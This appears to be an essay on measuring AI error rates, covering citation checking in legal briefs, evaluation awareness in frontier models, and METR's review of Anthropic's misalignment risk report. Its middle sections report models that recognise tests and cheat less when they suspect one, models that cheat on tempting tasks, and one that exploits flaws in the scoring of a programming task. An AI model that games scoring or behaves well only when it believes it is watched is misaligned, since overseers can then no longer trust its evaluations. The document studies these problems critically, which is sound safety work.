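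Under the rules, lawyers must make judgements that depend on the missing rates. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which allows less checking after earlier testing, also requires them to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations. New York's Part 161, in effect since June 2026, permits AI and offers a model rule that judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files a document, including people who represent themselves, must review AI-assisted work carefully and independently check that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Signing the filing certifies that they did so, and courts can impose sanctions if they didn't.

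A person can meet the part about invented cases by looking up every citation. It is much less clear what else a careful review should include, or how many errors it would catch. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material.

### Do statistics apply to a single brief?

Williams doubts that statistics can justify relying on AI for drafting as they can for document review, partly because each brief is unique. Checking a draft can also take as long as writing it, and an error rate may be the wrong standard for drafts. Missing 5% of documents can be acceptable in document review, but one invented case in a filed brief can bring sanctions.

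The weakest of these points is that each brief is unique. Every patient is unique too, and hospitals still measure how often a test is wrong. To count a tool's errors over many briefs, one needs a defined kind of task, such as motions to dismiss in New York contract cases, and a way to judge each draft. If 500 such motions contained no invented citation, the tool's rate of inventing citations on that task would probably be below 0.6%. Williams's own first requirement for a testing system is that it report failure rates by task, which would make no sense if statistics could not apply to unique briefs.

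Researchers can plant errors to measure how well a checker works. Williams describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that did this with legal briefs. The checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. The checkers reliably caught citations to cases that do not exist but were much worse at catching wrong page references and misdescribed rulings.

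Omissions are harder to measure, but one could estimate them by giving a tool the original files from 300 decided cases and counting how often its draft left out precedents the court relied on. The estimate would be rough, because the court may have overlooked something itself and the decision may have been in the tool's training data, but it would be better than none.

Williams's argument about cost is stronger. If an experienced lawyer needs three hours to check a draft for omissions, checking 300 drafts takes 900 hours, and a firm may have to repeat the work for a new version of the tool. Few law firms could afford this, which is a good argument for shared tests. A result for short contract motions is also weak evidence of how the tool will perform on a long criminal appeal.

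He is also right that a low error rate may still be too high. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and the tool invents one citation in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about 3% of briefs will contain an invented case, so a lawyer who files 100 briefs a year can expect about three with this error. But software can look up every citation before filing, so lawyers could leave that check to software, use measured error rates to decide how much research to repeat, and read the argument themselves. Filing a brief that nobody has read isn't justified at present, because no one has measured how often these tools leave out something important.

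### Models that recognise a test

A validation sample is good evidence only if the system treats test cases like real ones. An invoice sorter that can't tell the two apart will treat them the same way, but advanced AI models often notice signs of a test, such as an unrealistic company or an oddly convenient chance to cheat. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in audits where automated investigators put a model through situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Another investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audit transcripts, compared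 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These percentages don't show how much worse the models would behave if they believed the situation was real. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic has published almost nothing on the size or even the direction of the effect. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or might take a risk because it thinks the consequences are imaginary.

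A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. It made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

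If those figures held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five. But peralice spent only a couple of days on this, tested one task and called the results very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, not just as a sign that this was a test.

The same post has similar results. On tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression is that it cheats about as much as Opus 5.5 when the opportunity doesn't look like a trap. A low cheating rate on deliberate traps may therefore partly measure how well a model spots them.

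### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Test recognition matters most when developers use tests to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as low. It previously rated the risk as very low, but became less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

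In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case for the low rating, which described the situation as of July. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

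METR based its reasons partly on material that the public cannot see. It thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because it had seen examples missing from the published report. METR (2026) had also worked from an unredacted report when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Outside review with this kind of access is much more valuable than reading the public version.

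An argument from limited ability is reasonable, because a model that can't carry out a dangerous plan is safe in that respect even if it would try. A model's ability to recognize tests weakens this argument only if the model then performs below its ability. But the argument has to be made again for each more capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, after the period METR reviewed, and described them as its most capable models so far.

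Test recognition is easier to deal with in ordinary work. The invoice company can wait until the sorter has coded a month's invoices, then draw a random audit sample. No model can behave better on the audited invoices, because nobody has chosen them when it codes them. The error rate in that sample is therefore good evidence about the rest of the month, even if the model recognises every test it took before release.

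The audit can't show what an agent would do with an opportunity it hasn't had. If an agent handles 10,000 small invoices honestly and then gets access to the main bank account, its record covers only the small invoices. The company should set limits on the account with the bank before granting that access.
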